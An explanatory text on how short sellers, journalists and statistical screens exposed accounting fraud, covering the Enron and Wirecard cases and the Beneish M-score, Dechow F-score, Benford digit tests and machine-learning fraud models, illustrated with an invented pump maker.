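In October 2023 the SEC adopted a compromise rule that requires investment managers with large short positions to report them to the SEC every month, but the SEC would publish only the totals for each company. Trade associations for investment managers sued, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects. The SEC has since postponed the first reports until 2028. Under the rule, Calder's managers would learn how much these investors had bet against the company, but not that the woman phoning its clinics was one of these investors.

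## Enron and Wirecard: what short sellers saw and when others believed them

James Chanos began shorting Enron, an American energy company, in November 2000, 13 months before it went bankrupt. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020, 12 years after critics first attacked its accounts. In both cases outsiders found warning signs in published documents but could not see the internal records that would have proved them right.

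### What Chanos found in Enron's filings

Enron grew from a Houston gas pipeline business into a huge trader of gas and electricity, and by 2001 it ranked as the seventh-largest company in the United States. In October 2000 Chanos, who ran the short-selling fund Kynikos Associates, learned of Jonathan Weil's article from the month before on the accounting of energy traders. In February 2002 Chanos told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives what he had done next.

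Chanos called the method Weil had questioned "gain-on-sale" accounting. Suppose Calder, the invented pump maker, signs a contract to service a hospital's pumps for ten years and estimates it will earn $1 million from the work, in today's money. Under this method, it reports the $1 million as profit on the day it signs. If the estimate is too high, Calder must later report a loss. It can offset that loss by signing a bigger contract with another generous estimate, but the next correction will then be larger too. Chanos had often seen managers at other companies give in to this temptation.

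Chanos's firm started with Enron's annual report for 1999 and calculated that the company was earning about 7 percent a year, before tax, on the capital it used. Chanos thought that this capital probably cost Enron closer to 9 percent, so the company was reporting profits but making none once the cost of capital was counted. The return also seemed far too low for a company that dominated its market and could count future profits early. The gap between return and cost was the main reason he began to short the shares.

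Enron's filings gave Chanos other reasons for doubt. The footnotes described deals between Enron and separate entities run by one of its executives. Chanos's team read the footnotes repeatedly and couldn't work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. Senior managers were selling large numbers of their shares. Enron was also telling analysts that its new business of trading telecommunications network capacity could be worth $20 to $30 a share. Chanos knew from shorting telecommunications companies that a glut had already caused share prices in that industry to collapse.

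None of this proved deception, since an honest company can also earn a poor return, write obscure footnotes and be too optimistic about a new business. In his written statement, Chanos divided the companies he shorted into those that overstated their earnings, those with flawed business plans and those committing outright fraud. He gave Enron as an example of the first group, even though it had already gone bankrupt. Students at Cornell University had seen signs of trouble in the public figures before he did, when they calculated an accounting score in 1998 that suggested Enron was manipulating its profits.

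### Sharing the doubts

In January 2001 Chanos began inviting Wall Street analysts to his office to discuss Enron. Several admitted that they could not analyse the company and that investors had to trust it. One called its profits a "black box" but saw no reason to argue as long as Enron kept delivering them. Chanos blamed the banking fees that Enron paid the analysts' employers. The accounts were also hard to read. Joe Barton, a Texas congressman who owned Enron shares and had taken six accounting courses, told the hearing that he had spent an hour on the annual report without understanding it.

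Chanos presented his case to other investors at his firm's annual conference that February, and short interest in Enron rose afterwards. He also suggested to Bethany McLean, a *Fortune* reporter, that she look at the company's filings. In March she asked in the magazine how Enron made its money, and reported that people who recommended the shares couldn't tell her. Enron sent executives to New York to answer her questions, and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, complained to her editor. McLean questioned the share price, which was high compared with Enron's profits, but did not accuse the company of fraud.

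Enron's shares fell through the spring and summer of 2001, along with energy prices and the value of telecommunications companies. Traders then began repeating a more damaging claim, that Enron's agreements with its affiliated partnerships contained terms that could drain its cash if its share price dropped too far. If they were right, a low share price could itself harm Enron. The company disclosed somewhat more about the partnerships in a filing that August.

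### Sherron Watkins's memo

On 14 August 2001 Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive after six months in the job, citing personal reasons. Chanos considered a chief executive's sudden, unexplained departure the strongest possible warning about a controversial company, and he increased his bet against Enron.

Sherron Watkins, an accountant and Enron vice president, knew much more than Chanos did. She had begun working that summer for Andrew Fastow, the finance director, who ran some of the partnerships that had puzzled Chanos. She saw that Enron was using them to hide losses. If an Enron investment lost $100 million, for example, Enron reported no loss because a partnership had promised to cover it. But the partnership would have to pay largely with Enron shares, which Enron had supplied. Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the insurance became worth less as Enron's share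 price fell.

Watkins sent Lay an anonymous letter the day after Skilling resigned, and met him a week later with a longer memo. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She also told a former colleague at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, who passed her concerns to the partners on the account. She did not go to the SEC or the press.

Lay asked Vinson & Elkins to look into Watkins's claims, although she had warned him that the law firm had worked on some of the deals. According to Congressman Bobby Rush at the hearing, the lawyers called the accounting "creative and aggressive" and saw a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits, but concluded that Enron didn't need a wider investigation. Watkins's memo became public only in January 2002, when congressional investigators released it. Short sellers and reporters could have used it the previous August to understand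 the footnotes that Chanos had been unable to understand.

### Enron's last seven weeks

On 16 October 2001 Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million. It also told analysts that shareholders' equity had fallen by $1.2 billion, which its press release did not mention. Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller of the *Wall Street Journal* linked part of the damage to Fastow's partnerships. On 19 October they reported, using internal partnership documents, that he had made more than $7 million from one partnership in a year.

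The SEC had written to Enron on 17 October to ask about the partnerships. When the company disclosed the inquiry five days later, its shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day. The inquiry became a formal investigation on 31 October. On 8 November Enron restated its accounts and withdrew nearly $600 million of profit it had reported over four years. A smaller rival, Dynegy, agreed to buy the company but pulled out on 28 November, when rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

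In February 2002, a committee of Enron's board led by the law school dean William Powers gave the fullest early account of the fraud. It found that deals with the partnerships had inflated profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004, and a jury convicted Skilling and Lay in 2006. Lay died before sentencing, and a judge then set aside his conviction.

Chanos told the House committee that he couldn't think of a major American fraud in the previous ten years that a large brokerage's analyst or an outside auditor had uncovered. He said short sellers and financial journalists had exposed almost all of them. Dyck and colleagues' count shows that he overstated this, but he was right that neither the large brokerages' analysts nor the outside auditor raised the alarm at Enron.

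### Wirecard's early critics

Wirecard, based outside Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence of its own, it claimed to pass business to partner companies that paid it commission. Wirecard attributed most of the sales that prosecutors now call fictitious to three of these partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. It said a trustee held the commission in accounts on its behalf, so it could tell lenders or shareholders who asked for the money that it was safe elsewhere.

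In 2008 an officer of SdK, a German shareholders' association, accused Wirecard of irregularities in its accounts. Wirecard hired the audit firm EY to examine the accounts and later made EY its regular auditor. Prosecutors pursued two of the critics, who had bet against the shares without disclosing it. The undisclosed bets were a good reason to scrutinize the critics, but had no bearing on whether they were right about the accounts.

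Dan McCrum began writing about Wirecard in 2015 on a free *Financial Times* blog, where he questioned its profits and the high prices it paid for small companies in Asia. He later explained his theory to a parliamentary inquiry in Berlin. A company that invents profits must also invent the cash they should have produced, and auditors will eventually look for that cash. So it might buy a small business for €10 million and tell shareholders that it paid €40 million. The €30 million of invented cash then appears in the accounts as part of the value of the business. The next year the company must invent the same profits again and add some growth, so each purchase has to be larger than the last.

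McCrum's evidence appears in the *Sondervotum* (2021), the dissenting report by the inquiry's three main opposition parties, the FDP, Linke and Grüne. The parties consider the core of the political scandal to be that his central accusations were free to read for five years, but neither regulators nor auditors followed them up.

### The Zatarra report

In February 2016 two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published a 101-page report on Wirecard under the name Zatarra. They focused on money laundering, and accused the company of disguising gambling payments and helping businesses serve American customers illegally.

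McCrum believes the Zatarra report drew attention away from the false accounts. Wirecard was more profitable than its competitors and wouldn't say exactly why. After the report, many investors decided it probably made its money in a legal grey area that German authorities were willing to ignore, which would make the profits disreputable but real. Investors who believed part of the short sellers' accusation therefore had a reason to keep the shares.

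In February 2017 BaFin, the German financial regulator, announced that it was investigating the short sellers behind the report for market manipulation. EY approved Wirecard's accounts the following month, and most of the remaining doubts faded. McCrum told the inquiry that BaFin had shown no interest in the laundering allegations. He had heard that it pursued one of the short sellers over a technicality for a long time. BaFin treated the report as investment advice because it gave the shares a target price of zero, and the short sellers weren't registered to give such advice. The authorities eventually dropped the case.

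Earl, McCrum, the New York short seller Fahmi Quadir and another critic, Thomas Borgwerth, told the inquiry that they would have expected American or British regulators to discuss their questions with them. This is only their opinion, and the SEC had ignored complaints about Equity Funding for two years. But people who expect to be investigated for criticising a company have less reason to share what they know.

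Wirecard's share price rose from roughly €40 before the Zatarra report to more than €190 in September 2018, when the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies.

### Pav Gill and the Singapore documents

Pav Gill joined Wirecard in 2017 as its senior lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region, based in Singapore. In early 2018 a colleague told him that a finance manager had been teaching staff how to forge contracts. Gill helped start an internal inquiry, and the company hired a Singapore law firm, Rajah & Tann, which reported evidence of forgery. Wirecard then put its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, in charge of the matter. Gill left under pressure in the autumn of 2018 and kept copies of the documents.

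Gill's mother contacted journalists on his behalf, and one of them led the family to McCrum in October. McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma worked on the material for about three months. Their first article, published on 30 January 2019, reported that Wirecard's finance staff in Singapore were suspected of forging contracts and inventing movements of money. Gill's name did not become public until 2021.

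Wirecard denied the story and called it an invention when the *Financial Times* published more detail. McCrum told the inquiry that on the morning the newspaper asked for comment, the company leaked word of the coming article to traders in London. Wirecard later used the leak to accuse the reporters of manipulating the market.

Police in Singapore searched Wirecard's offices and seized documents after the first three articles. As McCrum understood it, Munich prosecutors saw no evidence that Germans had committed a crime in Germany. He and Palma then reported that managers in Germany had authorised some of the suspicious payments. Palma also went to the Philippines to look for companies that Wirecard's books listed as important partners, and found that they didn't seem to exist.

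### BaFin bans new bets against Wirecard

Wirecard's shares lost more than a third of their value in the days after the first article. On Monday 18 February 2019 BaFin prohibited investors from opening or increasing short positions in the company for two months. *Nachfragen zum Leerverkaufsverbot der Wirecard-Aktien* (Herweg 2020), a note from the office of an opposition member of parliament, calls the measure unprecedented in Germany. According to SdK (2021), the BaFin director responsible, Elisabeth Roegele, worked on it over the weekend, from 15 to 18 February.

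BaFin imposed the ban partly because of a tip from Munich prosecutors. They had passed on, without checking it, a claim that *Financial Times* staff had offered the news agency Bloomberg bribes to join in their criticism of Wirecard, and that Bloomberg wanted €6 million from the company to refuse. They also passed on a warning that short sellers were about to attack again. The witnesses were Marsalek himself and a British drug dealer with a conviction for money laundering. The prosecutor's fax wrongly described Marsalek as chief compliance officer, the person who makes sure that a company obeys the law. US authorities had already asked Germany for help in 2015 with a suspected money-laundering case that involved him. Three German political parties, the FDP, the Left and the Greens, concluded that the ban was unlawful and rested on invented facts.

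In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. McCrum testified that hackers had broken into his email and that BaFin used the stolen messages as evidence against him. Prosecutors dropped the case against the two reporters in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

According to the opposition parties, the authorities had to choose between two incredible-sounding stories. Either a company in Germany's leading share index was inventing sales on a vast scale, or respected journalists were conspiring with short sellers. Some suspicion of short sellers was reasonable, since they can profit from false rumours, but BaFin could have investigated both possibilities at once. It did ask Germany's accounting watchdog to examine Wirecard's accounts after the January article, but the watchdog was slow and had no power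 to search offices.

### The missing €1.9 billion

On 15 October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets and emails that suggested staff had invented much of the business credited to the partner in Dubai. Several of the supposed customers told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. The Munich prosecutors still didn't search Wirecard's offices, and left the company to clear up the allegations itself.

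That month Wirecard hired KPMG, another large audit firm, for a special audit. On 22 April 2020 the company told investors that KPMG had found nothing incriminating. But in the report, which came out six days later, KPMG said it had been unable to confirm that the profits from the partner companies between 2016 and 2018 were real, or that about €1 billion in the trustee's accounts existed. The trustee had stopped working for Wirecard and wouldn't cooperate.

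KPMG had not proved fraud, but it made it hard for EY to keep relying on the trustee's paperwork. EY contacted the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money, which replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of the assets it claimed. It acknowledged four days later that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June. Marsalek fled abroad.

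EY called the case an elaborate fraud intended to deceive investors and auditors. The opposition parties were alarmed at how readily EY had trusted the company's explanations as warnings increased. Even Cansel Kiziltepe, a politician from the governing coalition, said EY could and should have noticed, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald.

### Reviews and the Munich trial

In November 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published a review comparing the work of BaFin and the accounting watchdog with European standards for checking companies' accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found weaknesses in BaFin's independence from companies and the government, in how both bodies monitored the market, and in the watchdog's examinations. EU Reporter's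 *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020) notes two further findings: strict confidentiality rules may have kept the two bodies from sharing information, and teams inside BaFin sometimes failed to coordinate. People at BaFin who knew about the short sellers' claims may therefore not have passed them to colleagues who could have questioned the accounts.

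The review did not directly address short selling. Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, criticised it for leaving out the short-selling ban and the complaint against the journalists. ESMA had formally endorsed the ban in February 2019, so it was in an awkward position to judge it.

The German parliament's inquiry heard about 100 witnesses and produced a 4,500-page report. In a further 675 pages, the opposition parties blamed "collective supervisory failures" and a "German siege mentality" towards foreigners, as translated in BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*. They had a political motive, since an election was coming and Olaf Scholz, the finance minister responsible for BaFin, was a candidate for chancellor. The testimony about the false bribery story is stronger evidence against BaFin than the parties' explanation of why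 BaFin believed the story.

The trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, opened in Munich in December 2022. As of early December 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the date could slip again, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun denies the charges. He accepts that a huge fraud took place but says that he knew nothing of it, and that Marsalek and others embezzled profits from a real business. Oliver Bellenhaus, who managed the Dubai operation and is also on trial, has told the court that the figures were "synthetic fictions". dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reports that documents in the trial, including sham contracts and forged bank balances, have proved the fraud beyond doubt, but that none has conclusively tied Braun to it. The chat messages on his phone had disappeared by the time he gave it to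 prosecutors. The judges have nevertheless said several times that they don't believe him.

### Why one took months and the other years

| | Enron | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| Critics first bet against the shares | November 2000 | 2008 |
| Short sellers published a detailed case | None before the collapse | February 2016 |
| An insider took evidence to reporters | None known before October 2001 | October 2018 |
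| The company admitted false figures | November 2001 | June 2020 |
| Time from first bets to admission | 12 months | About 12 years |
| What short sellers could not prove | What the partnerships did to Enron's accounts | That the partners' sales and cash did not exist |
| What settled the matter | The restatement | The banks' replies to EY |

Chanos waited about a year, and he could be patient because his bet gained value for most of that time. Enron's shares traded at around $80 when he began, and they had lost about half their value by the time Skilling resigned.

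Someone who shorted 100,000 Wirecard shares at €40 before the Zatarra report would have had a paper loss of €15 million when the price reached €190. The shares were still above €100 on 17 June 2020 and fell to about €40 the next day, when Wirecard announced that the money was missing. This short seller would have had paper losses and paid borrowing fees for more than four years before the price returned to about €40.

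Enron also needed other traders to accept its promises every day, and they stopped once rating agencies cut its debt. Wirecard's invented business didn't depend on that daily trust, and lenders and new investors kept supplying the company with real money. The authorities' behaviour mattered too, but BaFin's short-selling ban explains little of the delay, because it lasted two months and began eleven years after the first accusations. The ban probably did more harm as a signal, since McCrum said that many investors took it to mean that Germany was protecting Wirecard.

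Short sellers did not supply the decisive document in either case. At Enron, the company's losses, leaked partnership records and questions from the SEC forced a restatement. At Wirecard, Gill's documents and the later leak to the *Financial Times* led to KPMG's audit, which led EY to ask two banks whether they held the money. The banks could have answered at any time, but the short sellers Earl, Perring and Quadir had no right to ask.

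## Finding fraud in public figures: accounting scores, digit tests and machine learning

Chanos found Enron's weaknesses by reading its filings closely. A statistical screen is cruder, but it can check every listed company at once, using figures that companies have to publish. It needs no informant and costs almost nothing to run. Researchers have built such screens since the 1990s. Companies that misstate their accounts tend to score high on them, but so do a much larger number of honest companies.

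### Why invented sales leave a trace

A company normally records a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Until the customer pays, the bill counts as an asset called a receivable. When managers at Calder, the fictional pump maker, recorded sales to 60 made-up clinics, they added profit to the accounts, but no cash ever arrived. Unpaid bills piled up, and profit ran ahead of cash. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash "accruals".

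The managers can't easily avoid this, because bookkeeping records every transaction twice. Someone who enters $15 million of false sales must also enter $15 million of something else, and unpaid customer bills, or receivables, are the easiest thing to invent. But receivables also rise at honest companies that grow quickly or give customers longer to pay.

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, read 2,190 enforcement releases that the SEC published between 1982 and 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. In the years when companies overstated their profits, a broad measure of accruals averaged 12.6 percent of assets, compared with 3.2 percent for listed companies in general. Receivables grew by 6.1 percent of assets, compared with 1.7 percent.

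The researchers were surprised to find that cash sales at the misstating companies also grew, about twice as fast as at other companies. Some of these companies really were expanding. Others had pushed goods onto customers at the end of a quarter or secretly agreed to take them back, so the customer and the payment were real but the transaction did not count as a sale.

### The M-score

Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, combined several such traces into one number, the M-score. He compared companies caught manipulating their profits with 2,332 others in the same industries and years to estimate how much weight to give each of eight ratios.

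| Ratio | How to calculate it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI (receivables) | Receivables ÷ sales, this year's figure over last year's | 0.920 |
| GMI (gross margin) | Gross profit ÷ sales, last year's figure over this year's | 0.528 |
| AQI (asset quality) | Share of assets that are neither short-term nor physical, this year's over last year's | 0.404 |
| SGI (sales growth) | This year's sales over last year's | 0.892 |
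| DEPI (depreciation) | Rate at which the company writes down its equipment, last year's over this year's | 0.115 |
| SGAI (overheads) | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year's over last year's | −0.172 |
| LVGI (debt) | Short-term liabilities and long-term debt ÷ assets, this year's over last year's | −0.327 |
| TATA (accruals) | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | 4.679 |

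The score is the weighted sum of the ratios minus a constant:

M = (the sum of weight × ratio over the eight rows of the table) − 4.84

A score above −1.78 marks a company as a likely manipulator. Some users set a stricter line at about −2.2, which flags more companies.

Harrow is an invented competitor of Calder that keeps honest accounts. Both companies report that sales rose from $85 million to $100 million, with a profit of $10 million and assets of $100 million. Harrow's customers owed it $17 million last year and owe $20 million now, which is 20 percent of sales both times, so its receivables ratio is 1. It took in $12 million of cash, $2 million more than its profit, because wear on its machines reduces profit without using cash. Its accruals are therefore (10 − 12) ÷ 100, or −0.02.

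At Calder, all the growth came from the 60 clinics. Its customers appear to owe $32 million, or 32 percent of sales, so the receivables ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.20 = 1.6. The managers also recorded made-up costs for the imaginary pumps, to keep the profit margin looking normal, and the company took in $7.5 million of cash. Its accruals are 0.025. If the other five ratios equal 1 at both companies, they and the constant add up to −4.292, and the scores are:

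Harrow: −4.292 + (0.920 × 1) + (0.892 × 1.176) + (4.679 × −0.02) = −2.42

Calder: −4.292 + (0.920 × 1.6) + (0.892 × 1.176) + (4.679 × 0.025) = −1.65

Harrow passes and Calder fails, mostly because of the unpaid bills. Beneish's model is a probit, which uses the normal curve to convert a score into a probability. Calder's score of −1.65 corresponds to about a 5 percent probability of manipulation, and Harrow's to less than 1 percent. Calder is therefore much more suspicious than Harrow, but it is still probably honest.

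The score can also miss a careful fraud. If Calder's managers forged bank statements showing that the clinics had paid, its receivables and accruals would look ordinary. Wirecard claimed to hold its invented money in cash, and by McCrum's account it hid some of the rest in overpriced acquisitions. Acquisitions raise the asset-quality ratio, but they also raise it at honest companies.

Cornell students calculated Enron's M-score in 1998, a year before this version of the score appeared in print. Beneish says his model also flagged Enron while he was advising its auditor, Arthur Andersen, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where he teaches. The school adds that the score flagged Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company that committed accounting fraud between 2016 and 2018, as early as 2017. These successes are hard to evaluate without knowing how many other companies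 the score flagged at the same time. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied the −2.2 cutoff to 25,468 Greek companies in 2011 and 2012 and flagged 8,486 of them, a third. Greece was then in a severe debt crisis, and customers who paid late would have raised the receivables ratio at companies that had committed no fraud.

### The F-score

Dechow and colleagues wanted a score that anybody could calculate for any company and that would show how often it was wrong. Their simplest version uses seven items from the published accounts:

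Predicted value = −7.893 + 0.790 (accruals) + 2.518 (change in receivables) + 1.191 (change in inventory) + 1.979 (soft assets) + 0.171 (change in cash sales) − 0.932 (change in return on assets) + 1.029 (1 if the company issued shares or debt, otherwise 0)

Soft assets are measured as the share of total assets other than cash, land, buildings and equipment. The value of these assets depends on managers' estimates, which makes them easier to inflate. The predicted value, *v*, gives a probability of e^*v* ÷ (1 + e^*v*). The F-score is that probability divided by the share of all company-years that the SEC found misstated, so a score of 1 means average risk.

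For Enron in 2000, the model's predicted value was −4.575, which corresponds to a 1.02 percent probability of misstatement. Dividing that by the average probability of 0.37 percent gives an F-score of 2.76. Enron was therefore nearly three times as risky as a typical company by this measure, but its estimated chance of being clean was still 99 percent. Soft assets made up 80 percent of its total assets, compared with about 52 percent at an average company, and its receivables had grown by an amount equal to about 18 percent of its assets.

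Dechow and colleagues tested the score on 494 misstated company-years and 132,967 others. About half of the misstated years fell in the highest-scoring fifth. Two possible cut-offs gave these results:

| Cut-off | Misstated years flagged | Other years flagged | Flagged years per misstatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score above 1 | 339 of 494 (69%) | 48,282 (36%) | 143 |
| F-score above 2.45 | 93 of 494 (19%) | 6,665 (5%) | 73 |

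A higher cut-off halves the wasted investigations but misses four out of five misstatements. Adding the number of employees, the use of leases and the share price hardly helped. The researchers calculated that if an investigation costs $1 and always finds the truth, the lower cut-off is worth using only when missing a misstatement costs more than $143.

These figures come from the same years that the researchers used to estimate the weights, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. In a fairer test, they estimated a fuller version of the model on 1979 to 1998 and applied it to 1999 to 2002. Only 3 percent of the misstated years in the later period were in the lowest-scoring fifth, so the ranking held up at least at the low end.

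The scores were already high before the fraud began. Misstating companies averaged about 1.5 in the three years beforehand, 1.9 during the misstatement and 1.0 afterwards. One explanation is that managers first use up the freedom the rules allow, then break the rules when it runs out. Some of the 48,282 false alarms may therefore be companies that were stretching the rules, and others may be frauds that the SEC never found, both of which the test counts as honest.

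### Why most alarms are false

Both scores have a problem that better accounting knowledge can't remove. If the base rate (how common the thing sought is in the population searched) is low, even a good test produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a regulator screens 4,000 companies, of which 1 percent, or 40, have misstated their accounts. The test catches 70 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 15 percent of the honest, which is much better than the F-score managed. It finds 28 of the 40. It also flags 15 percent of the other 3,960, which is 594. Of the 622 companies on the regulator's list, 4.5 percent are guilty. In general,

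share of flagged companies that are guilty = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of guilty companies that the test catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it flags.

If 10 percent of the companies had misstated their accounts, which is close to one estimate of the fraud rate at large US companies, the same test would catch 280 of the 400 that had and wrongly flag 540 of the 3,600 that had not. About a third of the flagged companies would then have misstated their accounts, even though the test is no more accurate than before. How useful the test seems depends heavily on the share of companies that misstate their accounts, which nobody has measured directly.

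Fraud-detection results from different countries are hard to compare. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* uses 48,746 company-years from Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2022 and classes 6,790 of them, or 14 percent, as fraudulent. The SEC's releases cover less than 1 percent of American company-years. If a model performed equally well in both countries, a far higher proportion of the cases it flagged in China would be fraudulent, largely because the Chinese data use a broader definition of fraud.

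A second test helps if it draws on different evidence. Suppose the regulator puts all 622 flagged companies through another test that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. It would flag about 20 of the 28 guilty companies and about 89 of the 594 honest ones, raising the guilty share from 4.5 to 18 percent. A second score based on the same accounts would help less because it would tend to flag the same fast-growing honest companies, as would short sellers who had read those accounts. A letter from Calder's billing clerk would add much more because it doesn't depend on how fast the company is growing.

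### Digit tests

Another way to get different evidence is to ignore what the figures mean and look only at their digits. In many large collections of numbers, such as river lengths or town populations, far more numbers start with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that start with each digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The formula gives 30.1 percent for a first digit of 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and 4.6 percent for 9. The pattern arises when numbers grow by percentages. Sales that rise 10 percent a year take more than seven years to get from $100 million to $200 million, with a first digit of 1 throughout, but only a little over one year to get from $900 million to $1 billion. People who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern.

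Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015) applied the law to whole financial statements. Their score takes the share of a company's reported figures that start with each digit, subtracts the share that Benford's law predicts, ignores the signs and averages the nine differences:

score = (1/9) × the sum over *d* of |observed share − P(*d*)|

They found that when companies corrected false accounts, the corrected versions followed the law more closely than the originals.

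Calder would probably pass the digit test. A financial statement might contain 100 figures. Changing sales from $85 million to $100 million turns one leading 8 into a 1, which shifts two of the nine digit shares by one percentage point each and moves the score by at most 0.002. Chance has a bigger effect, since an honest report of that length would commonly have anywhere from about 25 to 35 figures starting with 1. The test is more promising when managers have altered many entries, or when an auditor can run it on thousands of individual invoices.

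The digit test has the advantage that its expected frequencies come from a formula rather than from past frauds, so it can't be fitted too closely to the cases the SEC happened to catch. *Catch me if you can* (Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) builds a new score on Benford's law and also combines it with the F-score. The combination was the most accurate of the measures compared, as one would expect if digit-based and ratio-based scores produce different errors.

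### Machine learning on raw accounts

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, tried to improve on ratios that accountants had chosen by hand. They used a computer to look for patterns in 28 raw figures from each annual report, such as receivables, inventory and long-term debt. Their method builds thousands of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the figures, and gives more weight in each new tree to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Because fewer than 1 percent of company-years were fraudulent, the method trains each tree on only a small sample of the honest ones, so that they don't outweigh the frauds.

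They tested the model on later years than those it was trained on. For example, they trained it on 1991 to 2001 and tested it on 2003, and they repeated this for every year up to 2008. Each year they flagged the top 1 percent of companies, about 60. Over the six years the model found 16 misstated company-years, which made 4.5 percent of its flags correct. An older model based on the F-score's variables found 9, or 2.6 percent.

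Frauds that last several years make this kind of test misleading. If Calder misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004, a computer trained on the 2000 and 2001 accounts, labelled as fraud, may recognise the company in 2003 by its size and debts, without having learned anything about fraud elsewhere. Bao and colleagues knew this, so in such cases they relabelled the earlier years as honest. Their program matched the years of each fraud by the case number of the SEC's release.

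Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 cases in the researchers' data had two case numbers. When a company's figures were missing for a year in the middle of a fraud, the researchers had given each half of the fraud its own number, so the program no longer linked the halves. The car-parts maker Delphi, which the SEC charged over its accounts for 2000 to 2004, appeared as a known fraud in the training years and as a new one in the test years. Ten of the program's 16 successes came from the 17 split cases. When Walker restored the original numbers, the successes fell to 9 and the share of correct flags to 2.5 percent, slightly below the older model's.

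The journal published a correction in 2022, and *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) compares its figures with the originals. The corrected machine-learning model finds 10 misstated company-years and the older model finds 8. The machine-learning model went from 75 percent better than the older one to 13 percent worse on a measure that rewards putting frauds near the top of the list. It stayed about 8 percent better on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest company. Both results can be true because AUC counts improvements anywhere in the ranking, including the middle, which an investigator with time for 60 companies never reaches.

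Gow argued that the journal should retract the paper and perhaps replace it with a corrected version, because someone reading the paper and the correction could easily miss that the main result no longer held. Walker later counted 8 successes for each model and asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. Gow pointed out that a retraction doesn't require a finding of misconduct and said that errors of this kind are probably common in published research.

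The correction didn't solve another problem. Testing a model on later years is fair only if the labels it learned from already existed at the time, and the SEC's releases come out years after the fraud. Delphi's came in 2006, so nobody screening companies in 2003 could have trained a model on it. Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap between training and testing, but an earlier version of their paper put the average delay at about five years.

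Researchers have also begun to analyse the text of annual reports, such as managers' discussion of the year's results, along with the figures. Language models make it practical to process thousands of reports, but they make the timing problem worse. A model trained on recent text that covers Enron's collapse can label an Enron report fraudulent without detecting anything odd in it. Removing the company's name helps only partly, because the business and the figures also identify it. A convincing test would need reports published after the model's training ended, and several years for the frauds in them to come out.

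### Who can afford the false alarms

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compares seven fraud models by what their mistakes would cost their users. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud caught. In a simplified example from the Kelley School, with 10,000 companies, 60 of them fraudulent, the newer models would catch 42 frauds and flag 3,976 honest companies.

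None of the seven models was worth using for auditors, even among groups of companies where misreporting was more likely. An auditor has to look carefully at every client a model flags, and would almost always find nothing. Beneish, who tried to persuade audit firms to use his score, says their lawyers also worried about being sued over the false alarms.

Investors can be less careful because they don't have to prove anything. If they sell shares in a flagged company that turns out to be honest, they can buy another company's shares instead. Beneish and Vorst found that the M-score was worth using for investors, as was the F-score with a high cut-off, while the other models cost more than they saved. Consistent with this, Beneish, Lee and Nichols found in *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (2013) that shares in companies with high M-scores did worse than others in periods that Beneish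 had not used to build the score. The pattern held among companies with similar levels of short interest, so the score apparently contained information that short sellers' positions did not. Beneish has an interest in how his own model performs, though he and Vorst advise auditors not to use it.

The models are more useful to regulators than to auditors. Regulators can open only a limited number of investigations, which caps the cost of false alarms, and they work mostly in private. Beneish and Vorst estimated the harm to an honest company from share prices when the SEC refused a request for records about a company, since a refusal may lead investors to think the company is under investigation. The loss was fairly small, so several of the models were worth using for regulators.

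### Backdated stock options

Erik Lie's research on backdated stock options led to investigations of named companies. Suppose Calder's shares trade at $30 on 3 June and at $50 on 28 June. If the directors grant the chief executive options on 100,000 shares on 28 June but write 3 June on the paperwork, she can buy at $30 instead of $50, a $2 million gift hidden from shareholders. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave options out of its costs if the price at which they let the holder buy shares matched the market price on the grant date, so using a false date usually overstated profits as well.

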